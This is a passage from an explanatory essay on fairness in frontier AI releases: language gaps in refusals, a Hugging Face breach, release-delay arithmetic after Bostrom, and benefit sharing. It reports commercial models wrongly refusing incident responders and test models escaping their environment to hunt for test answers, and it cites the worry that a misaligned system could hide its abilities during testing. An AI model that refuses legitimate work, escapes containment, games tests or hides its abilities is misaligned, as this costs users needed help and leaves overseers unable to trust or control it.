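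Aya's results are especially odd, since it refused a third of the harmless requests but only a twentieth of the harmful ones. It does not officially support Somali. A Somali speaker using Aya would have many harmless requests refused and still get little protection from its safeguards.

Dahir tested small, older models and gave them all an English instruction to be harmless, so the results may not apply to the strongest hosted models. They still show why a developer should test harmful and harmless requests in the same language, since a model that refused everything in Somali would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

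Weak coverage is unfair because safeguards protect users and the people around them. The harmful requests in Dahir's study covered encouragement of self-harm, hate speech and privacy violations. If a model handles these worse in Somali, Somali speakers are the most likely to suffer, and they may already get less useful answers.

A filter that works in English but not in another language also endangers people who don't speak that language, because it leaves a dangerous capability available, and a resulting weapon could harm anyone. The developer's estimate of catastrophic risk will be too low if it comes only from English tests. Better coverage of neglected languages is therefore one of the few measures that clearly serve both safety and fairness, provided that the developer doesn't achieve it by blocking those languages more heavily.

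### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known wrongful refusals of 2026 followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records, so the security team used GLM 5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had entered through the software that processes datasets, taken credentials and moved between groups of internal computers. The company's own AI tools helped detect the break-in.

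The commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. With GLM 5.2, the team finished in hours what would normally take days. The commercial models did not refuse everything, however. In a later technical account quoted by the security company PromptArmor, Hugging Face says that Claude Opus and Fable refused "a large part of that work".

According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the attack came from two models that OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests. They escaped from their test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. The attacking models therefore had weaker safeguards than the models available to the people investigating the attack.

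This one case shows that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency. It doesn't show how often that happens, since nobody has counted the investigators whose requests went through. It also doesn't show that the refusals made the damage worse, because Hugging Face quickly found another model. The same filters may also have stopped attackers elsewhere without anyone hearing about it.

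Some people drew broader conclusions anyway. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already perform. His argument is fair for reading attack records, where GLM 5.2 was an adequate substitute, but much weaker for tasks at which closed models are far ahead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised open models for letting defenders work without anyone's permission. The company was more careful in its own report, calling the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

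In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argues that no leading provider offered a verified route for people responding to an attack. Anthropic's verification programme now covers the analysis of malicious software, but waiting about two days for an answer would still be slow in an attack that lasted about four days. SANS recommends testing a self-hosted model in advance, which is good advice for a company with the computers and staff to run one.

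### Fairness tests in system cards

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests of harmless requests, political even-handedness and election integrity, as well as the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

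The low refusal rate is of little use to a biologist because Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, not on Fable 5.1 with its extra filters. In June, the company also reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology queries. Both statements could be true because the tests covered subjects such as wellbeing and bias. The September card acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will still block some harmless requests. It says they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

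These tests do not appear able to stop a release. In the card's summary and introduction, Anthropic links its launch decisions to catastrophic and systemic risks and does not mention a bias score or wrongful-refusal rate that would prevent a launch. The release of Fable 5 also shows that the company will accept very high wrongful-refusal rates in an entire field. By contrast, OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that takes place before its own staff can use GPT-6 Astra. A developer could make a fairness test binding in the same way.

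### A test plan

Commey recommends that a release review measure separately how well safeguards deter misuse and how much they hinder legitimate work. A developer should do this for each group of users, and on the version of the model that the public will get.

The groups should include speakers of widely used languages and of several that models handle badly, with more than one dialect where possible. They should also include people whose ordinary work can sound dangerous, such as nurses, toxicologists, court translators and software maintainers. To check the effect of stated identity, testers can add a sentence about the user's nationality or religion to otherwise identical requests. Native speakers and members of each profession should write or check the requests, since a bad translation could itself cause a refusal.

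For each group, a reasonable plan would be:

| Error | Requests to test | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request refused | 2,300 | No more than 1 percentage point above the best-served group |
| Harmless request sent to a weaker model | The same 2,300 | The same gap, plus a comparison of the two models' answers |
| Dangerous request answered | 300 for each type of catastrophic misuse | None in the test |

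The figure of 2,300 comes from a standard formula for comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

requests per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 770 requests per group to tell a 1% refusal rate from 3%, and about 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%. *HealMed*'s 400 answers per language were enough to raise a concern about Zulu, but GPT-4o's true refusal rate in Zulu could be from about 1% to 4%. Using the same requests for every group, as Dahir did, makes the comparison more precise. A developer that compares twenty groups should expect about one false alarm, so it should repeat a worrying result with new requests before acting on it.

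For dangerous requests, 300 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%, while 100 would only show that it is below about 3%. Only authorised testers should handle these requests, and the developer should publish totals without the requests or answers.

The limits are harder to justify than the sample sizes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) advises against prescribing fixed outcomes, such as requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's, for systems with so many uses. It recommends collecting and disclosing information that people can use in context. The 80% rule would be a bad choice here. If a filter lets through 99% of one group's legitimate requests and 97% of another's, the ratio is about 98%, so the filter passes even though it blocks the second group's legitimate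 requests three times as often.

If a filter misses requests for catastrophic help in any language, the developer should hold back the dangerous capability until it fixes the filter. If the filter wrongly refuses one group more often than others, the developer should usually release the model and set a public deadline for repairs, because a delay would leave that group with nothing. The developer should not be allowed to close the gap by blocking everyone else more often. Toxicologists will probably be wrongly refused more often than any strict limit allows, because their legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones, so they need a way to get vetted access from the day of release.

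People can appeal only if they know a safeguard has affected them. Fable 5 at first gave some AI developers weaker answers without notice. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it later apologised and made the restriction visible. Fable users can now report a wrongful block, which helps Anthropic improve its filters but does not guarantee a decision on their own request.

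A better appeal process would let users request a review of a particular block, get an answer within a few days, and receive a refund if the block was wrong. Emergency teams need an answer within an hour, so developers should approve these teams before an attack and keep someone on call. Developers should also offer the appeal form in every language they test, because an English-only form will attract few complaints from the people whose requests the filter handles worst.

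## Deciding how long to wait

A developer that postpones a release to vet users and repair safeguards will probably have a safer model, but people who could have used the model go without it in the meantime. If the model would have led to better medicine, some of them may die because of the delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the best delay before launching superintelligence, an extreme case of release. Bostrom counts only people alive now, which is surprising because his astronomical waste argument counts mainly future people and can justify very long delays. He also assumes that a successful launch would bring cures for disease and ageing. His numbers therefore don't apply to an ordinary release, though some of his reasoning does.

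Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient who will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

### When a launch raises life expectancy

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everybody's risk at that level, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

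Suppose that a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives everyone those 1,400 years. It raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to about 67% if those years were twice as good as life today.

The 97% figure follows from the arithmetic, though it sounds absurd. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than 40. Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, he told a critic that calling 97% "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

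### How long to wait while the risk falls

Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people will die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses about two points. The gain is only slightly larger than the loss, and the best wait is about eight months.

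In Bostrom's formula, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
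|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, researchers finish soon, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Oddly, the formula therefore implies that people should accept more risk the less they expect from safety research. Under it, someone who expects almost no progress should launch at once, even with only a 50% chance of survival.

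That advice depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, which many people don't do. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 40 more years are worth about 18 of today's years, and 1,400 more years are worth about 33. The limit in the simple choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom adds discounting and two other refinements one at a time. With the risk falling by 10% a year, they change the best wait as follows:

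| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People also value extra years less the more they have | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The last version is the most realistic, because few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double the years they have left. But even in this version, someone who waits 8.4 years launches with about a one in five chance that everybody dies.

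### Moving quickly, then pausing

These calculations assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to improve quickly once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and can use it to help with their work. Progress would later slow as they run out of easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, it falls to about 14% after the first 3.6 months and about 10.5% after the following year. Another year would remove only about half a percentage point, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and there should be no pause if it starts at 1%.

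Bostrom's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. In a scenario where the system would normally be ready in five years and the starting risk is 20%, it is best to skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, which is plausible but unmeasured. A company could easily develop the capability quickly and then find a reason not to pause.

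A fixed pause is also worse than one that depends on test results. In Bostrom's version with testing, nobody initially knows how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers run a test whenever their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing.

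Even these tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and real tests could be worse. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might realise it is being tested and hide its intentions or abilities, so the most dangerous system could be the one most likely to pass. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

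### Why the worse off might prefer an earlier launch

People have different interests in the timing of a launch. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that an older person expects to live another 10 years and a younger person another 60. By Bostrom's basic formula, the older person should want to wait about four months and the younger person almost 13 years. The older person will probably be dead by then.

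Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Sick and old people are also less able to wait for the odds to improve. Giving priority to the worse off therefore favours an earlier launch than counting everybody equally would.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, which might seem to let them wait longer, but their youth only narrows the gap because they also die younger.

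The argument also depends on what makes a person badly off. Bostrom considers four ways of taking length of life into account:

| What counts as being well off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having many years left | Old and sick people | Earlier |
| Having already lived many years | Young people | Pulls it later |
| Having a long life in total | People who will die youngest | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
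| Reaching about 70, with little value in living longer | Young people, who may not get there | Much later |

Judging fairness by total length of life favours older people in rich countries, because today's children there can expect decades of medical progress. In poor countries, many children die very young, so it is harder to predict which age group this favours.

Bostrom rejects the idea that people should get less priority just because they have lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it, since without it both will have equally short lives.

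Bostrom calls the view that a life is complete at about 70 the "full cup" stance. It favours a later launch because a failure would deprive young people of a normal lifespan, which old people have already had. Bostrom thinks this view is tempting only because old age now often brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

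That study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that an 85-year-old has as strong a claim to another decade as a child does. Many people think a death at 8 is much worse than a death at 85. They could reasonably agree that the worse off should have priority and still want a slow launch.

### How unequal sharing changes the acceptable risk

Bostrom assumes that success would benefit everybody. He acknowledges that people in the leading country, or those who take part in the launch, might gain more, but he leaves such questions outside his paper. How the gains are shared makes a large difference to whether the poor should want an early launch.

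As an illustration, return to the case in which success brings 60 years of life instead of 40. Suppose that a particular person has only a chance s of getting the treatment after a successful launch and otherwise lives the usual 40 years. On average, success gives them 40 + 20s years, so a launch raises their life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × (40 + 20s) > 40

x < s / (2 + s)

The same reasoning works for the 1,400-year case:

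| Chance of receiving the benefit | Highest acceptable risk, 60 years | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 97% |
| 50% | 20% | 94% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 25% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A person with a 50% chance of receiving the more modest benefit should accept at most a 20% risk. Someone with no chance of receiving it should accept no risk, however much other people would gain. If the benefit is 1,400 years, even a small chance of receiving it can justify a large risk, so unequal sharing matters most when the benefits are moderate.

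A commenter in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, which could justify a risk of only about one in 78,000, and everybody else would face that risk without any benefit.

The argument for speed therefore depends on the benefits being shared fairly. Poor people are often the last to get new medicines, but a failed launch would kill them at the same time as everyone else. Anyone who cites poor people's suffering as a reason to hurry needs a credible plan for getting them the treatments.

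### The missing future generations

The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who would live after us. His calculation treats eight billion people dying at once as no worse than the same people dying at the same ages but leaving descendants.

Jan Kulveit, one of the forum critics, adds that besides years of good life, living people want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That argument leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which only favours caution.

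Another commenter calculated how much longer people would wait if they cared a little about the future. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best selfish policy is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still have a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, but roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch.

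Bostrom replied that he sees counting only existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics, not as a complete moral view. He thinks it is worth working out separately what each part implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. But a government can care less about future people than present ones and still be horrified by extinction.

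*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends a focus on the living more strongly, and opposes using the astronomical waste argument as a reason to slow AI down. But the 11-year result depends only on a willingness to give up a tenth of a very long life, not on that argument's enormous numbers.

### Risk without consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have an operation, but whoever launches superintelligence makes that choice for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for a thousand-year life.

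In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Everyone would refuse, but Bostrom's arithmetic gives the same answer, because a 1% risk of death takes almost five months off the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left. The example is more useful as an illustration of consent, because the driver at least asks the passengers, and a company racing towards superintelligence may not ask the people it puts at risk.

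Bostrom answers in the forum that a person can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient the odds without deciding for them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means that a favourable result gives no one permission to launch.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed among individuals. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic noticed that the simple formula would then justify killing 97% of people for certain if the rest lived for a little over 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple formula ignores distribution, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy alone cannot determine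 how long to wait.

### Doubts about the benefits

Bostrom's results also depend on superintelligence being the main way to escape ageing. Several forum commenters say he should have estimated the chance of longer lives without it, through better medicine or preserving brains for later revival. He agrees that a breakthrough would justify a longer delay. For example, if doctors could cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch in 50 years, because most people would still be alive then.

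He calculates that if death rates fell to the level he expects after success, most pauses would become only moderately longer with a 3% discount rate. However, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In the forum he said progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, but thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, people could get part of the benefit of superintelligence without its risk.

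Success might also turn out badly. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short forum commentary, lists outcomes worse than extinction among the paper's biggest omissions, and another commenter fears that a small group could use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. In the paper's calculation, people lose only their remaining years of life in a failure, so adding a chance of permanent servitude would lower the acceptable risk.

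Häggström is especially alarmed that Bostrom's tables sometimes favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk. That result comes from the simplest version, in which safety never improves and every future year counts equally. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, the best choice in the table for a longer life of the same quality is never to launch, even at a 50% risk. This makes the paper less reckless than Häggström suggests, but it also shows how little readers can trust the exact numbers. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy.

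### Pauses that go wrong

A pause could also fail to make anyone safer. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might make people less willing to accept one later, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

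A forum critic replies that many of these describe a failed pause. An international agreement that stopped development everywhere would not push it into secret projects, and one that covered algorithms would not leave a stockpile of improvements. The critic is right, but anyone deciding whether to support a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail in these ways.

Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to spend some of its own lead on safety than for governments to impose a moratorium or a worldwide ban. This kind of pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. It would be short, since he estimates the current lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might drive work into the military, while a worldwide ban would need enforcement so strict that it could become oppressive. He thinks a limited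 agreement might work if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, with both sides suspending large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors check.

### Delaying a single model by months

When a company postpones a model by six months, people lose what they would have done with that model before something comparable became available. The company and its competitors can keep doing research in the meantime, so the delay does not postpone the cure for ageing by six months. The company therefore cannot count 170,000 deaths a day as the loss from the delay.

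The basic comparison still applies, because a delay is worthwhile only while it reduces expected harm by more than it costs in lost benefits. In the invented example used earlier to compare decision rules, public hosted access brought 30 units of benefit, and a catastrophe cost 2,000 units. Suppose that the model will be obsolete after a year and that more safety work would cut the added chance of catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2%:

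| Length of delay | Benefit lost | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.2 | 2 |
| Three months | 7.5 | 2 |

The developer should wait if the work takes two weeks but not if it takes three months. Giving priority to the worse off would not justify the three-month delay, because the poorer half of the population would lose 2.5 units of benefit and avoid only 1 unit of expected harm. If the developer counted future generations and treated the catastrophe as a hundred times worse, waiting would avoid 200 units of expected harm, and the developer should wait in both cases.

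Bostrom's idea that safety improves fastest just after a system is ready can also help a developer decide how long to wait. The developer can test the actual model, fix the problems it finds and test again, and the first few weeks will probably reveal more than the same number of weeks a year later. Before testing, the developer should decide which results would extend the delay and which would end it.

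A delay protects far fewer people once a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. The developer should then check whether its own release would still add any risk, rather than keep to the original date.

The delay also doesn't have to be the same for everyone. A developer could give early access, similar to a defender-first window, to researchers working on diseases that kill quickly. If those researchers can use the model safely from the first day, the developer can delay the public release longer without making patients wait as long for better treatments.

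## Sharing benefits with people who lack access

Some people will never use a frontier model, no matter when its developer releases it. A farmer without electricity bears much the same risk from an engineered pandemic as a programmer in San Francisco, but benefits far less from the model. If people who bear a risk deserve a share of the gains, the developer owes the farmer some benefit. This could be something the model produced, such as a medicine or a software patch, help paying for access, or a share of the profits.

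### Patches, medicines and research

Sharing only a model's output is usually the safest way to help, and it can also reach the most people. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its free browser, Firefox, while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who installed the update benefited, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner.

For open-source software as a whole, Anthropic has delivered much less protection than its counts of flaws suggest. Anthropic published these totals in May, and Anthropic updated them in November:

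| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the figures differ because Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered its report, while VulnCheck counts only those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The higher number is the better measure of protection, since a patch works even if the maintainers never reply to Anthropic. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws,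 so it has some commercial interest in the argument.

Even so, 12% is low, mainly because of a shortage of people. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, but they were repairing their own code with their own staff, whereas open-source projects mostly depend on volunteers. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two poorly paid people.

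Free help can add to maintainers' work. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered projects free regular scans. By then, the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000, and some projects agreed to receive unchecked reports. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor, and had nine still to assess. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison slightly favors KIberblick because its 15 projects are easier to look after than Anthropic's 680, but it suggests that developers should put more resources into checking and fewer into searching.

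Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company now also sends engineers to work alongside the people who defend power grids and water systems, which is closer to what a short-staffed organisation needs.

Sharing patches also carries risk. From January 2027, under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will normally have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before the company discloses it. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, down from 45, because other AI models increasingly find the same flaws and so the details stay secret for less time. That reasoning is probably right, but a hospital that takes six weeks to install updates will be exposed for 12 days after the details are published, whereas under the old rule it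 would have finished in time.

Medicines and research are harder to share than software patches. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, but someone has to test a new antibiotic, manufacture it and get it to clinics. A developer could give a drug company early access to its model on the condition that the company supplies the resulting medicines cheaply to poor countries. The developer could also publish research findings for anyone to use, provided that specialists first check whether the findings would help someone make a weapon.

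### Credits, donations and free accounts

Subsidising access helps people who could use a model but cannot afford it. A provider can give them credits, a discount or a free account, or pay for computers on which they can run a model themselves. Credits for a hosted model add little catastrophic risk if the new users face the same safeguards and checks as everyone else. Subsidised computers are riskier, since people could use them to strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

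According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits when Glasswing began, along with $2.5 million in cash for two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. That is up to $25 in credits for every dollar in cash, though credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. The $100 million is also a maximum, and Anthropic's public dashboard tracks flaws and patches rather than credits spent.

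Apache did receive the $1.5 million. FOSS Force's *Does Acting Like Good Guys Actually Make Anthropic Good Guys?* reports that most donations to Apache go into a general fund for about 350 projects and their shared infrastructure. Split evenly among the projects, the money would come to about $4,300 each, which might pay a skilled programmer for a few weeks.

Other companies donate too. IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) reports that, a month before Glasswing, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But It's FOSS's *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack* argues that large donations tend to go to established foundations while smaller projects struggle. Funding one foundation is far easier than finding a thousand overworked volunteers, so smaller projects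 will keep struggling unless foundations pass the money on.

Subsidies also run out. Eligible open-source maintainers can get Anthropic's Claude Ultra plan free for six months, after which they have to pay, find another sponsor or go back to working without it. A project that relies on the model by then may be worse off than one that never had it. Three guaranteed years of a lower-tier plan would often be more useful than six months of the best one.

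### What a $36 task costs in Malawi

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Willison, in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*. Suppose somebody asks one of them to review a large set of documents, using two million input tokens and half a million output tokens:

2 × $8 + 0.5 × $40 = $36

World Bank figures for 2023 put national income per person at roughly $600 a year in Malawi and $80,000 in the United States. The same task therefore takes very different shares of a month's income:

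| Country | Income per person per month | Share needed for a $36 task |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | About $50 | 72% |
| United States | About $6,700 | 0.5% |

An American who had to give up the same share as a Malawian would pay about $4,800. These figures use average incomes, and most people in both countries earn less. Malawi is poor even for a low-income country, but at the upper limit of the World Bank's low-income group ($1,135 a year in the 2025–26 classification), the task would still cost 38% of a month's income.

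Prices are falling, though not fast enough to solve this. The same task would have cost $45 with the models that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced. A 75% discount, the largest Anthropic gives nonprofits, would cut the current bill to $9, or 18% of a month's income in Malawi.

Choosing a cheaper model saves much more. At the mid-2026 prices in the *LLM Pricing Tracker*, the task would cost about $5.22 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and 42 cents with the smaller V4-Flash. Even if V4-Flash became 4.6 times as expensive, the task would cost under $2. A cheap model that works well in their language would help many people more than a discount on the strongest one. But a subsidy is worth the money for jobs that only the strongest models can do, such as finding the hardest software flaws.

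### Electricity, internet access and skills

A free account does not help people who cannot get online. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with more than 90% in high-income countries. More than 500 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home.

People who are online may still lack specialised support, as many of the South Asian developers in Mozilla's survey did. They may also lack local data. Where households leave almost no digital records, as in much of Mozambique, a model will have learned little about local crops, prices or diseases. A developer could pay communities to collect this information on terms the communities set, as the Māori broadcaster does for its recordings.

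Free access can therefore widen gaps inside a poor country. Suppose a free model raises the income of anyone who can use it by 10%. An accountant in the capital who earns $300 a month gains $30, which is as much as a farmer earns in a month. The farmer, who can't use the model, gains nothing. Nobody is worse off yet, but the farmer could be if the accountant's wealthier clients use their own gains to buy up land.

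The same thing could happen in rich countries. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes repeatedly running out of usage on a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan and being unable to justify the $100 plan, which allows five times as much. He worries that people will soon be able to buy as much intelligence as they can afford, leaving the poor further behind. His prediction assumes that AI becomes very useful while computing stays scarce and expensive. But free tiers do have a related weakness, because they give everyone a small amount of usage and let richer people buy more.

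Subsidising institutions that already serve people who are offline can get round these barriers. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding, technology and support for 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Patients there don't need an account, a phone or English to benefit. Evaluations of the programme should measure how many clinics keep using the AI tools despite power cuts and staff changes, and whether their patients' health improves.

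Governments in poor countries can't easily pay for the missing infrastructure themselves. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) points to high public debt and argues that these countries should concentrate on adopting AI, by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use. That is sensible advice for a finance ministry choosing between a national AI model and better schools, but it does much less for a village that needs a power line. This is one reason to share money as well as access to AI.

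### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. By this they mean profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

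| Profits as a share of world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax brackets, so a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It donates 1% of its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. In total it donates $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Divided among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each per year, or considerably more for the poorest if the money went to them first.

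The promise is cheap for a company that probably won't get that rich. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year forever from 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, somewhat more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. With a discount rate of exactly 10%, the expected cost is about $1 billion.

They argue that American courts would probably allow such a promise, because judges assess a company's decision by what it knew at the time. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. The options later brought him more than $5 billion before tax, but that did not make them excessive when Facebook granted them.

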